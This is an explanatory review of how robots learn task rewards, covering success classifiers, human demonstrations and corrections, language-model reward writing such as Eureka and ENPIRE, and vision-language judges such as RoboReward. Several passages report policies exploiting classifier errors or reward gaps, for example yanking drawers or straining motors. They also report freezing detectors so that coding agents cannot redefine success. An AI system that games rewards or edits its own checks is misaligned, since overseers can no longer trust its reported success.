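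The remedy in that article, a method called MURAL, trains the classifier twice for each place, once with the place labelled a success and once with it labelled a failure, and compares how well the two labels fit. If the classifier treats each place separately, a place the robot has visited n times without success scores 1/(n + 2). A new place scores 0.5, and the score falls to 0.1 after eight such visits, so the robot is drawn to places it has not tried. A fast approximation made the method practical, and MURAL solved all the navigation and manipulation tasks in the team's tests.

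### A robot that practised overnight

In Singh and colleagues' system, a person must be available during practice to answer questions. Zhu and colleagues, whose 2020 experiments showed how badly a standard algorithm did without resets, built a system that needs a person only at the start. The user supplies 200 pictures of the completed task, which takes under an hour, and a version of VICE learns a reward from them.

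A robot that reaches its goal can stay there and learn nothing about other situations. Their main addition addresses this with a second policy, the *perturbation controller*, which takes turns with the first and disturbs the scene. The controller is rewarded for novelty, measured by the error one network makes in predicting the output of another network with fixed random weights. The error is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks as they become familiar, so the controller gets the most reward for creating scenes that the robot has rarely encountered. The main policy then has to perform the task from wherever the controller leaves it.

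An older approach trains the second policy to return the scene to a single starting position. In simulation, this solved the easier tasks, but results on the hardest one depended heavily on which position the researchers chose. That task also required a network that compresses camera images into a few numbers. The team trained this network beforehand and did not use it in its experiments on the real robot.

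The real robot, a three-fingered hand with one camera, learned to turn a valve to within 15 degrees of a set angle and to slide four beads along a rod until two sat at each end. One task took about 5 hours of practice and the other about 17. The finished policies succeeded from nearly all the test starting positions, whereas policies trained with the picture-based reward alone failed from most.

Zhu and colleagues ran these experiments overnight with nobody involved, but they describe the system as largely limited to a small workspace and "somewhat simplistic tasks". Mistakes in both tasks were also easy to recover from, because the beads could not leave the rod and the valve turned in place. In a kitchen, a cup can fall off the counter, and a perturbation controller cannot bring it back.

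### Success classifiers since 2024

Researchers still train a separate classifier for each task, and people often also help while the robot practices. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, steered their robots by remote control to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure per task. This took around 5 minutes, and the resulting classifiers were more than 95% accurate. The team added 20 to 30 demonstrations, and for most tasks an operator took over when the robot struggled. The robots reached 100% success on every task, including inserting a memory card and assembling a shelf. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours to learn, and fitting a timing belt took 6. Policies that only imitated a similar amount of human data averaged about 50% success.

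These classifiers stayed fixed during practice, yet the robots did not learn to exploit their errors. One likely reason is that the team collected extra examples wherever it noticed the classifiers making mistakes. The demonstrations and takeovers probably also kept the robots close to sensible behaviour, where the classifiers were reliable. A robot practising alone would have only the extra examples as protection.

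Work from 2026 follows the same pattern. *PAKT* (2026) gives a reward of 1 whenever a trained classifier's output exceeds 0.85. *GroundedDream* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each of its four real-robot tasks, using 80 recorded attempts per task. In its simulated tests, the classifiers classified 468 of 500 attempts correctly. Of the 32 errors, 24 were failures classified as successes, the kind of error a learner can exploit.

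### Demonstrations

A person who guides the arm through a slow pull shows both how to open the drawer and what the result should be. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain such a demonstration.

Inferring a reward from a demonstration is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, every behaviour is equally good, including the one in the demonstration. Doubling a reward does not change the best behaviour, and neither do the potential-based hints described earlier. A person might also pull slowly to protect the glasses, to spare a worn runner or out of habit.

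To weigh the candidates, researchers usually assume that people choose well but imperfectly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability of a demonstration ξ (xi), if the person's true reward is r, as

P(ξ | r) = exp(β·r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β·r(ξ′))

Here r(ξ) is the total reward of the demonstrated motion, and the sum runs over every motion ξ′ that the person could have shown. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks a motion with higher reward. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a very large β the person almost always picks the best motion.

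Suppose the person could pull slowly, jerk the drawer or leave it closed, and chooses to pull slowly. With β = 2, three candidate rewards give that choice these probabilities:

| What the person cares about | Slow pull | Jerk | Left closed | Probability of showing a slow pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Opening gently | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

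If the robot starts with equal belief in all three, one demonstration raises its belief in the gentle reward to 52%, and five such demonstrations raise it to 95%. But if the drawer was empty each time, more demonstrations like these won't help the robot learn whether the reward also penalises broken glasses, because a reward with that penalty explains them exactly as well as one without it. The robot needs a demonstration in which the glasses affected what the person did.

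Demonstrations are also harder for people to provide than photographs. The person must know how to do the task with the robot's body, moving the arm by hand or steering it remotely. Singh and colleagues object that requiring this gives up much of the appeal of reinforcement learning, in which the robot discovers for itself how to do the task.

### Comparisons

Choosing the better of two recorded attempts requires no skill with the robot. With only two options, the formula above becomes the *Bradley-Terry model*:

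P(person prefers 1 to 2) = exp(β·r₁) / [exp(β·r₁) + exp(β·r₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))]

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose a reward model with little training scores a slow pull at 0.5 and a jerk at 1.5. With β = 1, it predicts that a person will prefer the slow pull with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. If the person does prefer the slow pull, training raises its score and lowers the jerk's, each in proportion to the prediction's shortfall of 0.73. With a step size of 0.5, the scores become 0.87 and 1.13, and the predicted probability rises to 0.43. After training on many comparisons of different attempts, the model can score attempts that nobody has judged.

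Comparisons are good for ranking outcomes but can give little information about how far apart they are. In the earlier example, opening the drawer earned 1 and breaking it earned −c, and a cautious owner needed c = 999. With β = 1, an owner with c = 10 would already prefer the intact drawer more than 99.99% of the time, so repeated choices of it give almost no evidence about whether c is 10 or 999. It would be more useful to ask whether the owner prefers a robot that opens 99 drawers in 100 and breaks the other one to a robot that leaves them all closed. The first robot is better if c = 10 and much worse if c = 999.

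People may also have to make many comparisons. Singh and colleagues note that an influential 2017 method used about a thousand human comparisons per task, even in simulation and without camera images. They add that people find it hard to pick the better attempt early in training, when all attempts are equally bad. Training a single reward model on comparisons from many tasks and robots, as *Robometer* does, can spread the work of comparing across them.

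### Corrections

People also reveal what they want when they step in. Suppose the robot's arm is about to sweep past a glass and the owner pushes it 5 centimetres to one side. Jeon and colleagues treat the push as a choice among all the pushes the owner could have given, though a robot could instead treat it as a disturbance and return to its path. They bend the planned path smoothly through the new point and infer that the owner prefers this path to those that other pushes would have produced. Switching the robot off is likewise a choice between letting it carry on and having it stop where it is.

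A correction may contain no information about the goal, since the corrected path can still end at the drawer. It also does not show whether the owner was protecting the glass or the tablecloth beneath it.

In many systems an operator temporarily takes over the controls, and researchers disagree about how to interpret these takeovers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several approaches. Some methods copy the operator's actions as if they were demonstrations. Sirius also treats takeovers as evidence of how far people trust the robot. RLIF gives the robot a negative reward when the operator steps in, so the operator's own actions need not be good.

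*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked such assumptions against real behaviour. Eight people supervised a simulated arm on three tasks for about 200,000 recorded steps, controlling it themselves for about 40,000. The team rated the robot's situation at each step with a separately trained value function. When people took over, the robot's latest action was about as good as its actions at other times, but the value had levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. People stepped in because progress had stalled, so penalising only the latest action misattributes the problem.

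The corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations. They also often differed from what the robot finally learned, perhaps because the person grasped an object from the left and the robot from the right. *ROVE* (2026) similarly treats takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality.

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use takeovers to suggest what the robot should try, and define the goal with a separate reward for completing the task. Their method adds a bonus to every step under human control. An ordinary value function would also credit that bonus to the situations that led to the takeover, so the robot would learn to seek them out. The team avoids this by estimating all future reward with a second value function that ignores the bonus. In tests with one operator and a real arm, the method achieved success rates 10 to 50% higher than the alternatives on three tasks, with almost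 30% less human effort. The study of when people intervene is small and took place in simulation, so people standing beside a real robot in a kitchen may behave differently.

Some methods learn from takeovers without a separate reward. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) defines no reward function, but a person must accompany the robot throughout training and be ready to take control. *MILE* (2025) trains a model of when and how people intervene, and uses it to learn from as few as five attempts with takeovers. In its study with a real robot, people intervened about 30 to 40% of the time. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) notes that the main saving over full demonstrations is that people work only on the parts where the robot tends to fail.

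### One account of all the evidence

Jeon and colleagues argue that all these acts are choices that give evidence about a single underlying reward. To interpret an act, a robot needs to know what else the person could have done and what robot behaviour each option stands for. The same formula then applies to demonstrations, comparisons, pushes and the off switch. Fu and colleagues treat success pictures in a closely related way, deriving VICE by generalising inverse reinforcement learning to cases where people show only the outcome.

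The account also applies to language. A robot that never moves would obey the instruction "Do not go into the water." But a person who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so, and the robot can work this out by considering what else the person could have said. A tidy room is also evidence of what people want, since shoes lined up by the door suggest that somebody wants them there.

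If each act depends only on the underlying reward, the robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also work out which kind of evidence would be most informative. In Jeon and colleagues' simulated tests, demonstrations were the best choice at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for refining details.

The account's weak point is the model of the person. The robot usually has to guess which options the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong model could lead the robot to a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. For example, a robot that assumes people react to single actions will misread operators like those in the takeover study, who step in because progress has stalled.

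### The cost of each new task

The systems above needed the following for every task:

| System | What people provided | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 80 pictures, 25 to 75 answers | 1.5 to 4 hours |
| Zhu and colleagues | 200 pictures, taken in under an hour | About 5 and 17 hours, unattended |
| Luo and colleagues | About 1,200 labelled images, 20 to 30 demonstrations, usually takeovers and sometimes resets | 1 to 6 hours |
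| *GroundedDream* | 80 recorded attempts for the classifier | Mostly inside a learned simulation |

Any of these would take little time compared with the months a factory spends repeating one job. The earlier example of 100 homes with 20 tasks each requires 2,000 classifiers. An hour of photography for each would take 2,000 hours, as long as writing the rewards by hand. Luo and colleagues' 5 minutes per classifier would cut that to about 170 hours, but supervising 1 to 2.5 hours of practice per task would add 2,000 to 5,000 hours of an operator's time.

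Little of this work carries over between tasks. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited because it learns each classifier from scratch, even when tasks have much in common. Pictures of one open drawer may not help a robot recognise an open drawer of another colour in another house.

Somebody also has to take the success pictures before practice begins, and photographing a cleared table means clearing it first. That is reasonable for a chore the robot will do every evening, but not for a one-time request such as packing a particular suitcase. A robot that meets new tasks every day needs to take its goal from a sentence. A sentence takes the owner only a few seconds, but the robot then has to work out which outcomes would satisfy it.

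## Can a language model write the reward function?

A *language model* is a network trained on text, and current ones can turn a sentence into working code. A reward function is a short piece of code, so a language model can write one for "open the drawer" in seconds. It can also run the trial-and-error cycle that human designers follow, but doing so without people requires an automatic way to check whether the trained policy did well.

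### Reward design as a search

The idea of searching for a reward is older than language models. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) took evolution as their example. Evolution selects animals for reproductive success, but it equips them with hunger and curiosity, which guide behaviour from moment to moment. The paper therefore separates the reward r that a learner trains on from a *fitness function* F, which scores what the learner actually did. The *optimal reward* is the one with the highest expected fitness:

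r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the whole history of a learner that trains on r in a randomly chosen environment. The best reward depends on both the learner and the goal, so a designer has to try out candidates.

The paper's first experiment used the hungry and thirsty creature that Booth and colleagues later borrowed for their tests, and measured fitness by the same score over a life of 75,000 steps. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. The score ignored thirst, but a thirsty creature cannot eat, so every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst penalised it. In a second experiment, food appeared only in the second half of the creature's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions rewarded the creature for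 opening boxes, so it already knew how to open them when food appeared inside.

A good training reward can therefore look quite unlike the goal. But the search cannot begin until somebody has written F.

### One round on the drawer

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to write the candidate rewards. The model received a sentence describing the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what the simulator measures. Applied to the drawer, the search looks like this:

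```
best, report = none, none
repeat 5 times:
    candidates = model writes 16 rewards from (task, simulator code, best, report)
    for each candidate:
        policy = train a policy on the candidate
        score  = share of test attempts with the drawer 20 cm open
    best   = the candidate with the highest score
    report = its score and the size of each reward term during training
return the highest-scoring candidate from any round
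```

Suppose the best reward in the first round is

reward = closeness + opening

where closeness rises from 0 at 20 centimetres from the handle to 1 at the handle, and opening is the distance in metres that the drawer has moved. After training, the drawer opens in only 2% of attempts. The report shows that closeness soon reached 0.98 while opening hardly left 0, so the robot has learned to hover beside the handle. With this report, the model might write

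reward = 0.5 × closeness + grip + 10 × opening

where grip is 1 when both fingers touch the handle. If this policy opens the drawer in 60% of attempts, the third round starts from the new reward.

Eureka gives the model rules of thumb for reading the report. The model should rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero, and rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes during training. When Ma and colleagues removed the details of the separate terms from the report and left only the fitness score, average performance on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

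They ran the search five times per task, for up to 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 complete training runs. In simulation, one search took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors. If each training run needed only 1,000 attempts of 30 seconds on a real arm, 400 runs would take about 3,300 hours.

### Language models against experts

An earlier system, *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), gave the language model less freedom. One model filled in a template describing the motion, and a second turned the description into calls to reward terms that people had already written. Ma and colleagues built a version of this system to compare with Eureka. Their version for a cabinet drawer had three reward terms: bring the hand closer to something, move it away, and extend the drawer to a set distance. This approach matched Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but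 did much worse on tasks for many-jointed hands.

The main test of Eureka covered 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot. It compared Eureka's rewards with expert ones written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Eureka's rewards did better on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The experts had an advantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to their rewards. Eureka also had one, because its search could try up to 400 rewards and score them on the same measure used in the final comparison.

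One of the 29 tasks, in which an arm opens a cabinet, is close to the running example. Fitness is 1 if the simulator's measure of how far the cabinet is open exceeds 0.39, and 0 otherwise. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this task in *RF-Agent* to compare several automatic methods. They argue that Eureka wastes information by building only on its latest best reward. REvolve, a 2025 system, keeps a population of rewards and combines them. RF-Agent keeps every reward it has tried in a tree, and chooses which one to extend by balancing high scores against exploring branches it has seldom tried. The model then changes the reward's terms or weights, borrows from the most successful rewards, reviews the branch's history, or writes a deliberately different reward.

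Each method could try 80 rewards, and the team then trained five policies on the final one. The average scores on the cabinet task were:

| Source of the reward | With GPT-4o-mini | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness measure used directly | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Experts | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Eureka | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| REvolve, without human feedback | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| RF-Agent | 0.35 | 0.79 |

The first two rows do not involve a language model. In the other rows, the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of search. Results varied a good deal between training runs: REvolve's score of 0.57 had a standard deviation of 0.50. On three two-handed tasks, including stacking blocks, Eureka and REvolve with the smaller model reached less than half the experts' success rate. Both models date from 2024, so stronger ones would probably raise the scores.

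Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs repeated training runs. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids them by having a model rewrite its control program after each trial, which is faster but gives lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from large-scale training. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short subtasks, so that each needs only a simple reward. *MAPL* (2026) has a language model compare pairs of attempts by walking robots and turns the model's preferences into a reward based on differences in potential. It uses comparisons because, according to the paper, language models have a limited grasp of numerical reward values, so the rewards they write still need repeated revision and "substantial manual tuning" on complex tasks.

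### From the simulator to a real robot

A policy that does well in simulation can fail on a real robot because simulated physics is only approximate. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) identified a second cause in the search for a reward function. A simulated robot can often raise its score by straining its motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to favour rewards without safety terms.

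DrEureka makes two changes. It instructs the model to include reward terms for stability, smoothness and similar qualities, and it adds *domain randomisation*, which means training under many variations of the physics, such as different amounts of friction, so that the policy can cope with the real values. To set the variations, the system changes one physical property at a time and records the range over which a first policy still works. GPT-4 then chooses which properties to vary, and by how much, within those ranges.

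In the test, a small four-legged robot was supposed to run at 2 metres per second along a 5-metre track. With a reward and randomisation designed by experts, it averaged 1.32 metres per second. Sixteen DrEureka policies averaged 1.66, and the best reached 1.83. With the policy from plain Eureka, the robot did not move forward. With DrEureka's reward but no randomisation, it reached 1.21, so most of the difference from plain Eureka came from the new reward.

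The randomisation also depended on the measured ranges. When GPT-4 chose the variations without them, 15 of 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many tripped the motors' protective cut-off. Even with the full method, people still have to test its 16 policies on the robot to find the best. In a second task, turning a cube in a robot hand, the best policy turned it almost three times as far as the experts' policy, but the average policy dropped it sooner.

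### Writing the success test as well

*Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (Turcato, Iovino and colleagues, 2025) presents ARCHIE, a system that does not use repeated search. GPT-4 writes the reward once, along with one program that detects success and another that detects failure. The user describes the task and the conditions for success and failure, including the geometry.

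A reward written in one go often has badly balanced terms. If the robot gets 10 points at every step for touching an object and loses only a little for being far from the target, all positions look nearly equally good and it learns poorly. ARCHIE therefore adds a bonus on success that outweighs everything else:

bonus = 10 × T × max(sum of the positive terms, 1)

T is the maximum number of steps in an attempt, so with ARCHIE's 1,000 steps the bonus is at least 10,000. The rule would fix the problem of the rocking gripper described earlier, which collected a return of about 4.4 in attempts of 200 steps. The bonus for that task would be 2,000, or over 1,600 after discounting if the drawer opened at step 20.

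The drawback is that everything now depends on the success test. If the test checks only whether the handle has moved 20 centimetres towards the robot, dragging the whole cabinet forwards would earn the full bonus, which would outweigh any other term in the reward.

Turcato and colleagues tested ARCHIE on ten simulated tasks for one or two arms, including pushing, picking and insertion. ARCHIE's rewards led to high success rates on most of them. Simple hand-written rewards based on distance solved only a few, and control programs written directly by GPT-4 solved none. The team also demonstrated some of the tasks on a real two-armed robot, which followed trajectories from the policies trained in simulation.

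### Coding agents that run the experiments

The systems described so far learn in simulation. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) moved the whole cycle onto real robots. It used *coding agents*, which are language models that can run programs, read the results and revise their code without step-by-step instructions. The laboratory has eight stations, each with two arms, several cameras, a computer and its own agent.

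The work has two stages. In the first, people and agents together build three things for each task:

- **A success detector.** A person records a few minutes of successes and failures and states how accurate and how fast the detector must be. The agent then writes and tests a program until it meets those requirements.
- **A reset routine.** The agent combines ready-made tools for finding objects, planning movements and sensing grip force into a program that restores the scene.
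- **Safety limits.** If the robot leaves a permitted region, the attempt counts as a failure and the reset routine runs.

People assess these programs and the agents refine them. In the second stage, the agents can use the programs but cannot change them.

One detector checks whether a zip tie is fastened. The agent tried different prompts for an image-segmentation model, adjusted the cropping and depth thresholds, and arrived at a geometric test of whether the strap passes through the head of the tie. The test uses two camera views because a single view can mislead. It runs in under 150 milliseconds, or four to five of the robot's control steps. While writing the detector, the agent could study the detector's mistakes on held-out recordings, but could not train on those recordings or change how they were scored. Another detector, for inserting pins, combines the camera's view of the alignment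 with the depth of the pin and the force on the arm.

In the second stage, the agents try to raise the success rate. They read research papers, form hypotheses, edit the training code and run experiments on the robots, sharing their code as they go. On pin insertion, their methods included imitation of recorded behaviour and several kinds of reinforcement learning. The largest reported improvement on that task, 10.8 percentage points, came from adding a term that kept the learned policy close to the imitated behaviour.

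Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on demanding tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block into a target position (Push-T), putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. They count a run as successful if the robot completes the task within eight retries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on 40% of them could reach 99% with one try and eight retries, since 0.6⁹ is about 0.01. The tries are not independent, because the robot can react to its last failure, and the team argues that such recovery is essential outside the laboratory. That argument is fair when a pin misses its hole, but a robot that breaks a glass cannot retry. The reset routine can also place the robot at the start of the hardest step, for example with a pin already above the hole, so a score from such a start does not cover the whole chore.

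Going from one robot to eight cut the time to reach a full score on Push-T from about five hours to two, and the time to reach near-perfect pin insertion from over 1.5 hours to about 40 minutes. But total robot time on Push-T rose from about five robot-hours to about 16. The agents' use of language-model computation grew faster than the number of robots, partly because they spent more time reading one another's results.

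Push-T also shows how much harder real experiments are than simulated ones. The team first asked three agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, to solve it by writing control programs. All three succeeded in simulation, two of them within about two hours, but only one succeeded on the real robot. The team blames variation between trials in friction, contact and robot behaviour. In later tasks, the team encouraged the agents to combine programs with trained networks.

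### Does this solve the specification problem?

These systems automate a difficult part of reward design. On the cabinet task, a policy trained directly on the fitness measure scored 0.04, while one trained on RF-Agent's reward scored 0.79. When someone can define success in a line of code and has a simulator, a language model can now often supply the hints that make the task learnable.

But benchmark designers wrote the fitness measures that Eureka and RF-Agent used, so the goal was already coded before the search began. The search also favours whatever scores best on that measure, including any behaviour the designers forgot to rule out. If yanking the drawer works in 95% of attempts and pulling it gently works in 90%, the search will keep the reward that taught the robot to yank. The motor strain in the *DrEureka* work arose in the same way, and a person who knew what had been missing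 fixed it with a sentence.

Ma and colleagues accept that a fitness measure may not match what people want, and that open-ended tasks may not have one. They instead had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and comment in everyday language after each round. A large majority of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the resulting gait, though somewhat slower, to the one produced by the best automatic reward. The comments recover some of what the measure left out, but a person has to watch every round.

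These systems also need measurements that are not available in a real kitchen. Eureka's rewards use quantities that the simulator computes, and ARCHIE's programs read the exact positions of objects from its simulator. ARCHIE can copy a real scene into the simulator by detecting the objects with a camera, but only if a three-dimensional model of each one already exists. A policy trained this way may work in a home, but the robot cannot keep learning there with the same reward, just as the walking robot could not keep learning without motion capture.

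ENPIRE measures success with real cameras and force readings, so it comes closest to what a home would need. Like the success classifiers in earlier sections, it gets the goal from labelled recordings, although an agent uses them to write a readable program that detects success, instead of training a network. Freezing this detector stops an agent from rewriting the definition of success, but a policy can still find situations that the detector misclassifies, which is how frozen classifiers failed in the mug, cloth and book experiments. A second camera and a force reading make such errors less likely.

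The work that remains for people differs from system to system:

| System | What the language model writes | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | A motion description and settings for reward terms | The template and the reward terms |
| Eureka, RF-Agent | The reward | The fitness measure and the simulator |
| DrEureka | The reward and the physics variations | The same, plus a safety instruction and tests on the real robot |
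| ARCHIE | The reward and the tests for success and failure | The conditions for success and failure, and the simulator |
| ENPIRE | The success detector, reset routine and training code | Labelled recordings, accuracy requirements and checks |

Making the recordings would take people about as long per task as producing Luo and colleagues' labelled images did. They would also have to check a detector, a reset routine and safety limits for every task in every home, unless many homes could share them. Recordings also couldn't cover a one-time request, such as packing a particular suitcase, because nobody can record its success in advance. For that, the robot would need a judge that could decide from the owner's sentence and a camera image whether the suitcase was packed.

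## Can a vision-language model judge whether the robot succeeded?

A vision-language model (VLM) can take a recording of the robot and the sentence "open the drawer" and return a score. To use the same model for packing a suitcase, the owner only has to change the sentence. In the earlier example of 100 homes with 20 tasks each, typing 2,000 instructions at 10 seconds apiece would take under six hours, compared with about 2,000 hours for writing rewards or photographing successes.

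A VLM can also check the attempts faster than a person can. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, measured about 0.36 seconds per progress score on a single graphics processor. At one score per attempt, the two million attempts in those homes would take 200 hours to score, while a person would need about 1,100 hours to judge them. These savings make VLMs the leading candidate for a general way to give robots goals, provided the scores are right often enough.

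### Asking a model as it comes

The simplest approach asks a VLM, with no extra training, to estimate how complete the task is in each frame of a video. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) reports that plain prompting with the frames in order gives no meaningful estimates. A model can produce plausible percentages for ordered frames just by counting upwards. The paper's method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), therefore gives the model the first frame as a reference point and the others in random order, so it has to estimate progress from what each frame shows.

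GVL works much better with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro than with open models. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the open models could follow the video but were bad at producing numbers. Their method never asks for a number. It gives the model the video so far, states that the video shows a robot completing the instruction, and asks whether that is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to "True" as its answer:

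rₜ = log P("True" | video up to time t, instruction)

Suppose this probability is 0.02 while the gripper is far from the drawer, 0.2 when it holds the handle and 0.8 when the drawer is open. The rewards are then −3.9, −1.6 and −0.2, so they rise as the task advances.

Researchers usually test such scores with *value-order correlation*, which measures how closely the scores follow the order of the frames in a successful recording, with 1 being a perfect match. On 497 successful recordings, with the open model Qwen3-VL 8B, GVL reached 0.32 and TOPReward 0.94. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a different set of recordings, GVL did better, scoring 0.57 to TOPReward's 0.43. The TOPReward paper suggests that Google's interface may partly explain this result, because it forces the question into a chat format that weakens TOPReward.

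A clock would get a perfect 1 on this test, since the test only measures whether the numbers rise. Chen, Harrison and colleagues therefore also paired 150 successful recordings with wrong instructions. The average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to a drop in probability from about 19% to 0.6%, so the score clearly depends on the instruction. But 19% is low for recordings that all show success, so a designer cannot read the number as an ordinary probability and has to find a suitable threshold by experiment.

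In a third test, a version of the method with a larger Qwen model scored 279 attempts, 129 of which had failed. It gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time. That is impressive for a model with no robot training, but a robot that has just started to learn fails most of the time, so even a low error rate on failures can produce many false rewards. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of successes and 10% of failures, and the robot succeeds in 5 attempts out of 100. The detector will accept about 5 successes and 9 or 10 failures, so two thirds of the rewards will go to failures.

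### Making failures out of successes

Training a VLM on robot recordings should help, but most recordings show a robot succeeding. Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, consists of demonstrations. A model trained only on successes can learn to label every attempt a success. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) solves this by turning successful recordings into examples of failure in two ways.

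- **Relabelling** keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for that instruction, a partial success for putting the pepper on the shelf, and a failure for cleaning the pot.
- **Clipping** keeps the instruction and cuts the video short. A recording of a drawer being opened might end when the gripper reaches the handle.

Each example gets a score from 1 to 5 based on the final scene. A 1 means no relevant change, and a 2 means a small but insufficient change. A 3 means good progress, but with a major requirement or several requirements unmet. A 4 means one minor requirement is unmet, and a 5 means all requirements are met.

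Language models do most of the labelling. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans a different kind of failure for each score from 1 to 4. A smaller model writes the new instructions, and GPT-5 mini then rejects examples whose score doesn't fit. The team added recordings from RoboArena, a project where people test robot policies on real robots and score the results. The team then trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 examples.

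For the benchmark, a person checked each of 2,831 further examples. The measure is the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. These are some of the 22 results:

| Model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
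| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.887 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before the extra training | 0.892 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last place) | 1.607 |

GPT-5 mini's second place probably overstates its accuracy a little, because the model helped to create and filter the labels, and the people who checked the labels could read its reasoning. On the RoboArena recordings, which people had scored, its error was 0.862, slightly worse than that of Qwen3-VL 8B before training (0.847). The newest general models in the ranking date from December 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

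Removing the artificial failures from the training data raised the 4B model's error on the benchmark from 0.845 to 1.450. On the RoboArena recordings, though, the model did just as well without them (0.797 against 0.806). Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena, which uses one type of robot, covers too few situations to train a general model. But the rest of the benchmark contains failures made by the same method as those in the training data, so some of the gain may come from this similarity between training and test.

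The rubric covers only the final scene, so a robot that yanks a drawer open should still score a 5 for "open the drawer". An owner can add "without breaking the glasses" to the task far more easily than a designer can add a term to a formula. But the owner still has to think of it, and the glasses have to be visible to the camera.

### A trial on a real drawer

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a robot could learn from these scores. They used a small arm with a pretrained policy and two tasks that were new to it, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling out a drawer. The learning algorithm adjusts the random noise from which the policy generates its movements. In each condition the arm practised for 6,000 steps, or at least 85 attempts, with one reward at the end of each attempt. The team then ran 20 test trials per task:

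| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

On the drawer task, rewards from RoboReward led to 16 successes and rewards from the person led to 18, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference on the monkey task, 10 successes against 15, is more likely to be real, though 20 trials are too few to be sure. The two VLMs differ by only 0.24 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differ greatly.

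Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for reasoning about robots, made some basic mistakes. It gave a 5 to an attempt in which the arm missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and a 2 to one in which the arm opened the drawer. It also gave a 5 when a monkey was still hanging in the gripper above the towel. When the researchers asked it to describe the video of the missed handle, it said that the fingers closed around the handle and the arm dragged the box backwards. They suggest that the model fills in a typical story from partial evidence.

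### Using real failures

Laboratories have plenty of real failures, but these are hard to score for progress. If a gripper grasps the handle, slips off and ends up farther from the handle than it started, it is unclear what percentage of the task the robot completed.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, avoided the problem by imitating failed attempts. They trained a small reward model on demonstrations and played parts of some backwards, so that the robot seemed to undo its work and the correct progress score fell. A robot could then use this reward to practise a new variation of a task, given only an instruction. ReWiND did twice as well as the alternatives in simulation and improved pretrained policies on a real two-armed robot by a factor of five.

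*Robometer* keeps the rewound videos and adds comparisons, which let it learn from real failures as well. Its training minimises the sum of three errors:

L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference

For the *progress* error, the target at frame t of a successful recording with T frames is t/T, so with eight frames the targets run from 0.125 to 1. For the *success* error, the target is 1 at the last frame and 0 at all earlier ones, and the frames labeled 1 get extra weight because they are rarer. For the *preference* error, the model receives two recordings and one instruction and predicts which recording shows the robot carrying out the instruction better.

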